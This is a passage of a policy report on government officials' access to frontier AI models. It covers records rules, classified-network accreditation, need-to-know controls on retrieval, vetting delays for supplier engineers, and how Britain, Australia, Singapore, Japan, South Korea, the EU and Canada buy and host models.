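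The US National Archives already had a memorandum on third-party messaging apps when it reminded agencies of their duties in February 2026. In August the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) demanded that the Interior Department stop shredding records and using disappearing messages, citing allegations of a "culture of secrecy". In November Jamie Raskin, a senior House Democrat, wrote to the FBI and four other agencies about what he called widespread destruction of records, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026). These allegations are unproven, but if they are accurate, the problem was not a lack of clear guidance.

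The Institute for Government is more relaxed about private messages. It calls the spoken word "the original disappearing message" and argues that a proper record of the advice and the decision is what matters. That is sensible for two ministers discussing when to meet, but less helpful for a chat with a model, because the chat may itself be the advice.

Approved tools may have a better chance of replacing private chatbots than they had of replacing WhatsApp. A minister can switch chatbots by herself, but she needs WhatsApp because the people she wants to reach use it, and she can't move them all to a government app. A UK review led by Anthony Finkelstein, a former national security science adviser, should provide some evidence in early 2027. The UK Government's *Terms of Reference for an Independent Review* cover how the channels available on official systems affect the use of unofficial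 ones, but they do not mention AI, so he may leave chatbots out.

### Which findings would favour which remedy?

Looser disclosure rules would be justified if expecting publication made officials with a good approved model ask blander questions, and this made their advice worse. The British research gives little support for this effect among civil servants, though it can't rule it out for chatbots. Even clear evidence of the effect would support protecting sensitive chats from early release more than letting officials delete them.

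If unapproved use fell sharply after a department introduced a comparable tool and left its disclosure rules unchanged, that would be evidence for better tools as the remedy. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, and could test this by comparing the number of visits from its networks to public AI sites before and after that date. It would need to ask staff separately about use at home. It could also vary who can read the tool's logs. If staff used the tool more when only records officers could read them, fear of managers would be part of the problem, and restricting access to the logs would be the remedy. On present evidence, better tools and guidance on what they may upload look like the most promising remedies for ordinary officials.

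Enforcement would be the right response if people with good tools and clear instructions still moved sensitive work to private accounts or deleted it when they expected scrutiny. The messaging cases suggest that those who do this are mainly ministers and their close advisers, who are also the hardest people for a records officer to discipline. Enforcement can also be weak. Destroying requested information is an offence in Britain, but by 2016 the commissioner had never prosecuted anyone for it, because a case had to begin within six months of the deletion and complaints usually took longer than that to reach him.

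## Classified networks and security clearances

Even a very good approved chatbot can't help the trade official with the most sensitive paragraph of her draft, which covers what two allied governments have privately promised to do. She needs a model on a classified network, and some officials already have one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven system in Operation Epic Fury. Frontier models can therefore inform very sensitive decisions. It is less clear whether they can do so without weakening secrecy, and how much worse a model's advice is without an internet connection.

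### Why an approved chatbot is not enough

Officials approve a chatbot for information up to a stated level of sensitivity. According to a report on Joint Base San Antonio's website, GenAI.mil accepts controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and a green banner reminds users what they may share. FedRAMP High also covers only unclassified data.

When an official pastes text into a chatbot, the text goes to the servers that run the model, and copies may stay in her chat history, logs and backups. If the text is classified, people without clearances may be able to read it, and foreign intelligence services can try to reach the servers over the internet. A supplier's promise not to train on her data does not prevent the breach, which happens as soon as the text arrives.

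Security staff call this a data spill, and DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) has a section on dealing with spills. Somebody has to find and remove every copy. The information stays classified even if the official deletes the markings or paraphrases it.

She can sometimes ask a more general question, such as what usually happens when an ally joins sanctions late. That reveals little, because thousands of people might ask it. But she would get much better advice by asking about one bank and two named allies, which would reveal a lot.

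### How harmless facts add up

Unclassified facts can become classified in combination. Suppose the trade department's files show that an official has booked flights to two allied capitals, an economist has asked for one bank's trade figures, and a lawyer has set aside the last Thursday of the month to review an order. Each fact reveals little by itself, but together they suggest which bank the government will sanction, when, and which allies are helping. If the bank learned this, it could move its money first.

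Until recently, a person would have had to find those three items among thousands. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of files, so 100 files make 4,950 pairs and 10,000 files make almost 50 million. A model can search a large collection for related items in minutes, without comparing every pair. The effort of searching therefore protects such connections much less than it used to.

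A model on an unclassified system may produce a classified reply even if nobody has typed in anything classified. This would be a spill, because the system is not approved to hold classified information. The reply would carry no marking, and the official who reads it may not know enough to recognise the problem.

The department could stop its models from searching widely, but that would remove much of their value. It could also classify more of its routine files, but then officials and the public would lose access to a lot of harmless material. Classifying the summary achieves less if all the facts are public, because a foreign government can give the same facts to its own model. The summary might still reveal which facts American officials thought worth combining.

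Software may eventually catch some of these cases. The Pentagon is starting a pilot that will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive material (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo announcing it called outdated classification and declassification procedures "endangering" to the department's mission. But software generally needs access to the secret that a dangerous combination would expose in order to recognise that combination. It would therefore probably have to run on a classified network, where an unclassified chatbot could not easily query it.

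### How a model reaches a secret network

The model must first run in an accredited data centre. Cloud companies run separate regions for classified work, and the government approves each one up to a particular level. The Pentagon's level for Secret data is Impact Level 6. AWS says its Secret Region is approved at that level, GovCloud only at levels 4 and 5, and its ordinary American regions at level 2. Microsoft runs its Top Secret cloud in buildings approved under a separate intelligence standard for secure facilities.

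For work up to Secret, DISA's assessment can lead to a provisional authorisation for the cloud company to host the Pentagon's systems. DISA's guide covers nothing above Secret, which may be why Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7, the label for the most highly classified systems, a "semi-official term".

The consultancy Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* describes a Secret cloud as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network. Staff can't reach the supplier's public service from inside it, so they have to bring in a copy of the model through a controlled transfer and check that nobody has tampered with it. The copy includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. These are the supplier's most valuable property, so the supplier has to trust the cloud company and the government to guard them.

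The system must then be tested and authorised to operate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for intelligence agencies. Its *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* requires a security assessor to examine the system and an authorising official, who must be a government employee, to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. One person can't do both jobs. The authorising official may approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse, and must explain the decision. If a breach could do severe damage, the official can't delegate the decision.

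He also has to decide separately for each network, so approval on the Secret network does not carry over to Top Secret. Agencies should accept one another's assessments where practical, but ODNI advises them to test any configuration differences in a new environment. Its reasoning is that the agencies' systems are so connected that when one agency accepts a risk, it in effect accepts it for all of them.

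Each new version of a model has to repeat part of the installation process. A supplier can replace a public model overnight, but on a closed network somebody has to transfer the new version, test it and record the change. An update is still quicker than a first installation, because the data centre and its authorisation usually stay in place. Slower updates have some benefit for users, because a team that has tested a model knows it won't change halfway through a crisis, but the team also has to work with the model's faults for longer.

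A contract therefore does not by itself give officials access to AI on classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as "now approved" for those networks, but analysts could not necessarily use it that week.

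Most of these steps come from executive-branch policy, so officials could shorten some of them without Congress. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to get authorisations accepted across the department quickly. But any waiver that removed the separation between a secret network and the internet would also remove the protection it provides.

### What the model loses on the way

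Web search is the most obvious loss. The Army's CamoGPT can process classified information on SIPRNet but cannot access the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, published by SOAA, an association for special operations troops. Without search, a model has no information about events after its training ended unless somebody supplies it. The trade official might get a thoughtful analysis of a shipping firm that misses the firm's change of ownership in the spring. Her agency can import news and company registers into the network, but somebody has to choose them and keep them current.

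Models tend to reach classified networks before the tools that connect to them. When AWS put Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its Top Secret cloud, customers got that model and one other, which turns text into numbers for searching. The software that connects a model to an agency's own documents, or lets it carry out a series of tasks, was left for later releases. When GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds a year later, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) still listed better support for agents as future work. Until such tools arrive, officials have to find the relevant files themselves and paste them in, and they may miss an important one.

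Technical support is also worse on classified networks. If a public model gives a strange answer, the customer can send the whole conversation to the supplier, but an engineer without a clearance can't see a conversation from a classified network. Somebody has to recreate the fault with invented facts, which doesn't work for faults that appear only with the real ones.

The supplier also loses the usage data it would normally have. AWS promises not to retain customers' prompts or share them with the models' developers. This helps secrecy, but it also means that a supplier can't notice when analysts keep getting the same wrong answer or when somebody is misusing the model, so the agency has to watch for both. Microsoft said it was still improving monitoring and safety guardrails, among other things, on its classified clouds.

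These losses may matter more than the age of the model. The defence official who was much faster with Claude at home complained about missing functions on an unclassified platform, and a closed network usually offers even fewer functions. But a model can criticise a single long memo without the web or an agent, so the classified copy may be almost as useful as the public one for that task.

### How far behind the classified models are

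Public announcements show when several models reached classified clouds. GPT-4 had reached Microsoft's Top Secret cloud by May 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret* (2025) gives the date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) gives the date for a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

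| Model | Classified cloud | Public release | Announced there | Access lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft, Top Secret | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | AWS, Top Secret | 22 October 2024 | 13 January 2025 | 83 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AWS, Secret | 29 September 2025 | 22 November 2025 | 54 days |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft, Secret and Top Secret | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |

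The lag between a model's release and its availability on classified networks fell sharply in less than two years. GPT-5.2 reached a Top Secret cloud sooner after its release than Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the unclassified GenAI.mil. Frontier models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a 35-day lag amounts to about 1.3 points, a difference few officials would notice in a memo.

These dates may understate the delay, because they come from companies that announce successes and have no reason to publicise a model that got stuck. A model can also be in a classified cloud before officials are allowed to use it. Microsoft confirmed that GPT-4 was on its Top Secret cloud in May 2024, but Microsoft (2025) dates the authorisation of its OpenAI service for Top Secret work to early 2025, and DISA's authorisation for Secret work to February 2025. Measured to authorisation, the lag for GPT-4 was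 nearly two years.

Public information does not show recent models continuing the trend either. GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach even Microsoft's unclassified government cloud, and Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) did not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. That was still faster than GPT-4o, which took about three months to reach the same cloud in 2024, judging by Microsoft's announcement (2024). In September, Emil Michael said that Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, but Vincent does not report which.

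Having a classified network does not guarantee access to the best model. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary model testing, so he may have wanted the models more for testing than for advice.

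### Need-to-know when one model searches for everyone

Even with a clearance, an official may read a classified document only if she needs it for an official task. A sanctions official with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may not read about submarine patrols if her work doesn't require it. This rule limits how much one spy or careless employee can give away.

A model that serves a thousand users could reveal classified information to people who aren't allowed to read it, depending on how the model gets the files. If an agency trains the model on them, the information spreads through the weights, and ACX Technologies (2026) argues that nobody can then isolate the Secret material from the Top Secret. The firm's briefing is a weak source, but the worry is reasonable. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about submarines, for example, but users regularly find prompts that get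 around such refusals. The safe course is to treat every answer as if it came from the most highly classified file in the training data and to admit only the very few users who are allowed to read all of that data.

Agencies can avoid most of this by leaving the model as the supplier made it and having separate software fetch files when somebody asks a question. The software identifies the user, checks which files they may open, searches only those and passes the relevant passages to the model. The reply generally needs at least the highest marking of any passage it draws on. The software has to check access before the model reads anything, because the model may repeat part of any forbidden file it reads in a summary. For the same reason, the agency has to keep saved answers and memories from one user's chats out of another's.

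Even a refusal can reveal information. If the system refuses to show the official three files about the bank, she learns that somebody is collecting secrets about it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* includes one document on exempting information from discovery, so that a search does not reveal that it exists, and another on attribute-based access. Under attribute-based access, software admits or refuses a user according to facts about her, such as her job and clearance. ODNI's risk rules require systems to keep verifying a user's access with current information after she has joined the network.

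Access attributes are a rough substitute for judgement about who needs a file. The software may let everyone on the sanctions team open all 4,000 sanctions files, although an official on the team needs only about 20. This did little harm when she had no time to read the rest. But a model can search all 4,000 whenever she asks a question, and connect facts she was not meant to put together. An agency that gives a model access to its files without first tightening permissions therefore weakens need-to-know, even if its rules stay the same.

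Tight permissions make the advice worse in a way that is hard to notice, because the model can't warn an official that a file she may not open contradicts its answer. A human adviser often can't see the file either, but a colleague who knows more can tell the official to speak to another office before she goes ahead, without saying why. An agency could do something similar by sending some of her questions to an official with wider access, who would decide whether she should see more.

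Hegseth has moved the Pentagon towards sharing data. The Department of War memorandum lets the Chief Digital and AI Office direct the release of any department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who denies that office's request for data must justify the denial to an under secretary within seven days. Requiring a valid purpose is close to requiring a need to know, so the memorandum does not abolish the need-to-know rule. But refusing a request now takes more work than granting it, so busy officials will probably grant too many.

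Using a model on a closed network seems fairly low-risk for secrecy if the model reads only what an official gives it and carries nothing over from one user to another, since the official could have given the same pages to a cleared colleague. Most of the added risk comes from giving one model access to many files and letting many people use it, which is also how an agency would benefit most from it.

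### Who at the supplier needs a clearance

Most people who build a frontier model don't need a security clearance, because they train it on unclassified data and the government copies the finished model. Engineers need a clearance if they run classified servers, read a classified prompt to find out why it failed, or help an agency write a test from secret files. Coalfire says that everyone who operates a Secret cloud for the Pentagon must be a US citizen with a favourable background investigation and a clearance at the right level. The requirement covers even administrators who don't intend to read the data, because they usually have enough access to do so.

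US clearances match the three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The first two require the same kind of investigation, and Top Secret requires a deeper one. Access to some intelligence needs further approval. The government-wide figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting. The council groups Secret clearances with other moderate-risk jobs and Top Secret clearances with other high-risk jobs. The figures for contractors' staff, who include suppliers' engineers, come from an official meeting reported by the job site ClearanceJobs.

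| Time from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Government's target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Contractors' staff, all cases, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days |

The rows for the government and for contractors are not comparable, because officials recently stopped leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. The last row is the relevant one for a supplier. An engineer who starts the Top Secret process on the day a model comes out will wait about eight months for a clearance, and by then the company will probably have released a better model.

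Adjudication, when an official reads the results of the investigation and decides, takes just over half of that wait, 126 of the 243 days. The investigation takes 97 days and starting the case takes 20. For Secret, adjudication takes 117 of the 197 days. The figures don't show how much of this time someone spends working on the file and how much the file spends in a queue.

GAO has found the official statistics on clearance times too unreliable for ODNI to do its oversight job. Jones, in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, cites GAO's finding that 86% of the timeliness statistics it analysed were inaccurate. Two Performance Accountability Council reports for the same quarter give different times for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, 67 days and 60 days, though one may be an average for the quarter and the other the figure at its end. GAO also found that the average time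 for a first Top Secret clearance rose from 2022 to 2025. Investigations then sped up, and early in 2026 the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reported their best times in over a decade.

### Citizenship

Under Executive Order 12968, only US citizens can normally get a clearance. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access for a specific project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's own country. Naturalised citizens are eligible, though investigators look closely at relatives, money and loyalties abroad, which can lengthen the process.

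AI companies employ many researchers who were born in other countries. A green-card holder may have designed the part of the model that is failing on a classified network and still be unable to see the failure. He can advise a cleared colleague in general terms, but this is slow and may not work. The citizenship rule does not stop him from improving the model itself, so it restricts support and testing much more than research.

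Clearance requirements also affect competition. Microsoft and AWS have run classified clouds for years and already employ cleared staff. A young company with one excellent model and mostly foreign-born engineers will find it easier to sell through one of them than to build its own cleared team. The government gets the model but becomes more dependent on a few cloud companies.

### Britain's levels

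Britain's main national security clearances are the Counter-Terrorist Check, Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC allows regular access to Secret material. DV is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material, and it includes a long interview and a review of the applicant's finances. An engineer who maintained a model on a Top Secret system would probably need DV.

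When the National Audit Office criticised vetting delays in January 2023, the government's targets were 25 working days for SC and 95 for DV. The DV target, about 19 weeks, was longer than the current US target for Top Secret.

Britain relies less on citizenship. Foreign nationals can get Security Check (SC) clearance, though departments reserve some posts for British citizens. Applicants normally need to have lived in the country for about five years for SC and ten for Developed Vetting (DV), so that investigators have enough history to check. A researcher who moved to London last year would therefore usually be excluded, much as under a citizenship rule.

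### Faster clearances and the reasons for vetting

Long waits keep skilled people away from work that the government says is urgent, though not everyone has to wait to start. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80% of US workers begin on a preliminary decision, based on quick checks, while the full investigation continues. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Starting a job also doesn't necessarily give someone access to classified files, so an engineer hired to maintain a secret system may have little to do until access is granted.

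The case for vetting rests partly on how much damage one insider can do. CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold Moscow the names of agents inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets executed several of them. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

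Both men had passed vetting, which somewhat weakens the argument for long investigations. Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. Both were born in the United States, so a citizenship rule would not have stopped them. But in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He needed no clearance to reach them, but his case shows why governments worry about staff at AI companies in particular.

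Teixeira's case is the closest to that of a supplier's engineer. He had access because he helped run the computers, and he used it to read intelligence unrelated to his job. Colleagues noticed and warned him, but supervisors did not report everything they knew. A need-to-know check on each file, or an alert when an IT specialist began reading about Ukraine, would probably have done more to stop him than another month of background investigation in 2021. With an AI model to search the files, he could have found more in less time.

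American vetting has been moving in this direction, with continuous record checks that send alerts to security staff replacing reinvestigations every five years or so. The Performance Accountability Council says these checks still turn up useful information that nobody had reported. But alerts needing investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, which helped push the backlog of cases from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000. The same investigators handle new applicants, so monitoring cleared staff more closely can make applicants wait longer.

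Agencies could cut some delays without dropping any checks. About 3% of cases are returned because of missing fingerprints or incomplete forms, and each takes an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Agencies can already use software to decide the simpler cases, which saves weeks, but only 39 do so, against a target of 68. Adjudication takes up more than half of a contractor's wait, so it is probably a better place to save time than the investigation.

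Suppliers can also avoid the wait for clearances by keeping a few cleared engineers ready and training them on each new model before it ships. Within the Pentagon, an office takes about two days to accept someone whom another office has already vetted, so these engineers can start work almost at once. Small firms can't easily afford to pay cleared staff while they wait for a classified contract, so the government could keep a shared pool of cleared testers and lend them out. These testers would need to know several companies' models well, and few people do.

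## How the rules and access differ between countries

Other governments want advice from the same few companies' models, but they buy, host and restrict those models under different rules. If the rules explain access, governments with similar rules should have similar access. Comparing the United States with six other countries and the European Commission, the EU's executive, is a rough test of this.

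### How a British department buys a model

If the trade official worked in London, her department would start by estimating the cost of the whole contract, because the main competition duties in the Procurement Act 2023 apply only above a threshold, about £135,000 including tax for central government. Above that, the department must normally advertise the contract. It can run a single-stage competition, or one with several stages in which it tests each bidder's model on the department's own questions before choosing. It then announces the winner and usually waits eight working days before signing, so that losing bidders can object. The Act also allows direct awards in listed cases, such as extreme urgency or when only one supplier can do the job, but the department must usually publish a notice explaining why.

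A framework is often quicker because a central body runs the competition once and fixes the main terms. Departments then order from the suppliers it chose, as US agencies do from the Multiple Award Schedule. The UK's G-Cloud catalogue of cloud services works this way. A framework can normally last up to four years, which is a long time in AI, though an "open" framework can last up to eight if it reopens to new suppliers during that time. The Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025, and orders from older frameworks still follow the previous regulations.

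Three groups deal with suppliers. The Government Commercial Function, the civil service's network of buyers, handles the largest ones for the whole government, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). A newer Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence handles small and growing technology firms, and individual departments manage the rest. More than 5,000 buyers have completed at least one phase of digital training, which should ease the skills shortage that auditors found. The government also plans a joint purchase of cloud services worth £10–40 billion over ten years, partly to gain influence over suppliers, but has delayed completion from December 2025 to April 2027.

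Britain has no equivalent of the FedRAMP certificate. Each department judges a product's security for itself, usually against principles from the National Cyber Security Centre. The UK Government's AI playbook (2025) tells departments to involve their commercial staff from the start and to have the right assurance in place. Departments must also check data protection. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported that the data regulator would publish guidance on the checks to make before buying off-the-shelf AI tools.

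Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, dissolved DSIT, which had run much of this work. The Institute for Government says digital government moved to the culture department, while AI moved to the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office. A department with a question about buying AI may now have to ask two others.

### What British officials may use

Treasury ministers, special advisers and officials have Microsoft Copilot and HMT-GPT, an internal tool that runs on Claude and ChatGPT. They may not use consumer chatbots for official business, according to a minister's June 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). The minister didn't say which versions of the models HMT-GPT uses, so the Treasury's access lag is unknown.

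Other departments made different choices. The education department encourages staff to use Copilot Chat but also approves Claude, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Education* (2026). The business department offers Copilot and a tool called DBT Assist, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). The tax authority bought 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Its staff must complete 90 minutes of training before getting a licence.

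Programmers may have had a wider choice of AI tools than policy advisers. CDDO's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) offered public bodies licences for Claude, Gemini and other coding tools for up to six months.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions once banned ChatGPT and similar tools. Civil Service World's *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* describes how the department lifted the ban by rewriting its acceptable use guidance. This required no change in the law. For official business, staff may now use the AI tools they have access to, except DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

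### Sensitivity and hosting in Australia

An AI assistant's usefulness depends heavily on what staff may type into it, as the experience of Australia's Attorney-General's Department shows. Antony Spence, who runs the department's IT support, said it first allowed AI tools only for information already in the public domain. Those tools were of limited use because they could not process most of the staff's data, according to iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM*. The department now runs Copilot Chat and Google's NotebookLM in cloud accounts it controls, and staff may use them with information classified PROTECTED, the lowest of Australia's three security classifications. Staff can therefore get AI help with some classified work without a separate secret network.

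Australia's Department of Finance also allows Copilot for information up to PROTECTED, but its staff may put only OFFICIAL information, the label for routine business, into public chatbots. The chatbot limit matches national policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* covers ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the agency's *Tools* says the government wants public servants to feel confident using them for information up to OFFICIAL. Each agency has to apply this policy itself, so a cautious one could still hold back.

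The Australian government has also built its own service, GovAI Chat. A trial for up to 5,000 people began on 28 April 2026, according to a Department of Finance brief, and a larger trial followed. The service started with OFFICIAL information, and techpartner.news' *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* reported that it should accept PROTECTED information from late 2026. GovAI offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google, Nvidia and others, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*.

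GovAI Chat, the government's own chat service, may use only models hosted in Australia and must do all its processing there. The OECD notes that its hosting companies need certification under a national scheme. However, the finance department is open to hosting abroad for agencies that connect their own software to a model. An official could type OFFICIAL information into the public version of ChatGPT, whose servers may well be overseas, but could not send it abroad through GovAI Chat. The stricter rule makes more sense as preparation for handling PROTECTED information than as a way to protect what people were typing in April.

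Agencies can also buy directly. OpenAI won a one-year, A$50,000 contract with the Australian Treasury in June 2025, then a second government contract for which it was the only company invited to bid, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). Competition rules evidently did little to delay these small purchases.

### Government-run assistants in Singapore and Japan

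Singapore and Japan each built an assistant that sits between officials and commercial models. Staff type a question into a government website, which checks who they are and passes the question to a model under terms agreed once for everyone. The government can replace the model without moving staff to a new product, and it decides what the system saves.

Singapore's assistant, Pair, began in 2023. Open Government Products, the government team that builds it, describes its chat tool as a secure version of ChatGPT for public officers. The tool is free to them, and the model suppliers keep no logs, according to Pair's *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*. Some officials work on devices that are separated from the internet and cannot run the chat tool, so the team made a version that answers by email. Email is a clumsy way to question a model about a draft, but it gives those officials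 access.

Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that more than half of Singapore's 150,000 public officers use Pair. Open Government Products' quarterly report, *Pair*, counted 94,559 monthly users, or about 63% of officers. It also reports that most officers use AI only for basic tasks such as search and rewriting. Singapore has therefore largely solved the access problem, but most officials do not yet ask AI for advice.

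GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that, for more sensitive work, several agencies can run Google's Gemini in data centres with no internet connection, including one that serves the police and other home security services. Officials are also testing an assistant that can carry out tasks. Its security controls can stop it from deleting files or emailing outsiders, and will stay in place if the government changes the underlying AI tool.

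Japan started later but expanded access quickly. Its Digital Agency built an assistant called GENAI (also spelled Gennai) for its own staff, then opened it to about 100,000 government employees on 29 May 2026. The agency plans to reach around 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI” Targeting 180,000 Employees*. That is more than 60% of Japan's general civil servants, who number roughly 290,000 according to Digital Today's *Japan disaster minister reveals use of closed network AI Gennai*.

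GENAI runs on a closed government network. One minister said his staff use it to draft his answers to parliament, check the facts themselves and give him the draft for final approval. This is close to the AI advice an official in a private office would get, although drafting an answer is easier than deciding policy.

In July the Japanese government's AI service, GENAI, offered several Anthropic models and Amazon's Nova Lite, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*. Japan's Digital Agency is also trying three Japanese models on a Japanese cloud. Officials compare answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and choose the one they prefer. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* says the trial should encourage investment in Japanese AI and support the country's technological independence. The results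 will inform purchases from fiscal 2027.

Of the tests these governments have described, this is the best one for measuring what officials lose when their government prefers domestic models. Its main weakness is that people may prefer an answer in fluent Japanese to a correct one. Having experts grade the models' answers to a sample of policy questions would help, especially if the questions were hard enough that the models give different answers.

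### South Korea's separated networks

South Korean officials long had a more basic problem because public bodies kept the networks that handled their sensitive work apart from the internet. SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* explains that they did so under a National Intelligence Service policy. An official who wanted ChatGPT's help with a draft on her work computer had to move to a machine with internet access, then either ask her question without the files or get permission to transfer them.

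The intelligence service is replacing that uniform separation, which lasted 19 years, with the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). Son reports that it sorts data into three grades (confidential, sensitive and open) and applies different controls to each. A body can then connect AI and outside cloud services to its work network for the lower grades without weakening the protection of its confidential data. Officials will lose most of this benefit if they grade harmless drafts as confidential to be safe.

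In November 2025 the South Korean government also announced a shared system that brings selected private AI tools inside government networks, according to MLex's *South Korea initiative to let public-sector workers use outside AI tools* (2025). GovInsider's *Robust, open data foundations power South Korea’s AI digital government vision* explains that the government chose to subscribe to local companies' products instead of developing its own models. That saves time, but the safe tool available to officials inside the network may be weaker than an American one outside it.

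Son writes that the government is increasing incentives because some institutions have held back from the reform. Part of the reason may be that three authorities still impose separate requirements. The interior ministry oversees government data centres, the science ministry certifies cloud security and the intelligence service controls N2SF, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Vows to End Siloed E-Government Systems*. A body that satisfies the new framework can still be waiting for a cloud certificate.

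### The preference for home-grown models

The European Commission gave its staff access to AI early. Its research arm has run a platform called GPT@JRC since spring 2023, offering state-of-the-art models to more than 10,000 people, according to *The Proof Is in the Eating*. GPT@EC, a general tool for Commission staff, followed in October 2024. It offers a choice of models suited to different tasks and levels of sensitivity, including open-source and "sovereign" ones, according to the Commission's *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool* (2024).

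This arrangement probably limits the choice of model most for the hardest questions. An official who wants help with a speech can use almost any model on the list. For help with planning sanctions, the Commission has more reason to want a model that it can run itself or that a European company controls, and the most capable models meet neither condition. The gap in capability may also matter more for sanctions, because the question is harder.

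The Commission's translation department made a similar choice for the model it released in July 2026. Slator reported that the department built it on Mixtral 8x7B, a December 2023 open model from the French company Mistral, as part of the Commission's focus on European technology. Training on EU documents can improve the model's terminology in 24 languages, but is unlikely to make up for two and a half years of progress in reasoning. The department presented the model as better for EU topics, not as a replacement for the strongest general models, and an older model may be adequate for translation.

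Canada has gone further with its main in-house tool, CANChat. The government runs it in Canada and prefers models trained there, which it says reduce reliance on foreign technology and reflect the Canadian context. Shared Services Canada's *CANChat* gives the example of recognising that the tax deadline is April 30. A good foreign model can do that too, so reducing reliance on foreign technology is the better argument for Canadian models.

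In November 2025 the Canadian government's IT department began a one-year licence for Command A, a model from the Toronto company Cohere, for C$339,000, a very low price for a whole government. The Logic (2026) reported in February that CANChat would reach all public servants, but they may not use it for sensitive or classified work. The trade official could ask it to tidy a public speech but not her sanctions draft. Many officials also have Microsoft Copilot.

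Governments that use foreign models risk losing access to them, and domestic rules cannot remove that risk. On 7 July 2026 a committee of British MPs warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology. It cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so that limit was probably short. The European Commission had a similar problem in May, when OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5 but Anthropic had not agreed to provide Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission wanted access to examine security concerns, so the setback affected oversight more than advice.

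A domestic supplier protects a government against being cut off, but its officials must use a weaker model every day. Keeping a domestic model as a reserve would reduce quality less than making it the default. Britain has so far mostly bought foreign models while subsidising local companies. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme for British AI firms.

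### Comparing access

| Government | Models or tools | Information allowed | Buying and approval | Hosting | Wide access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
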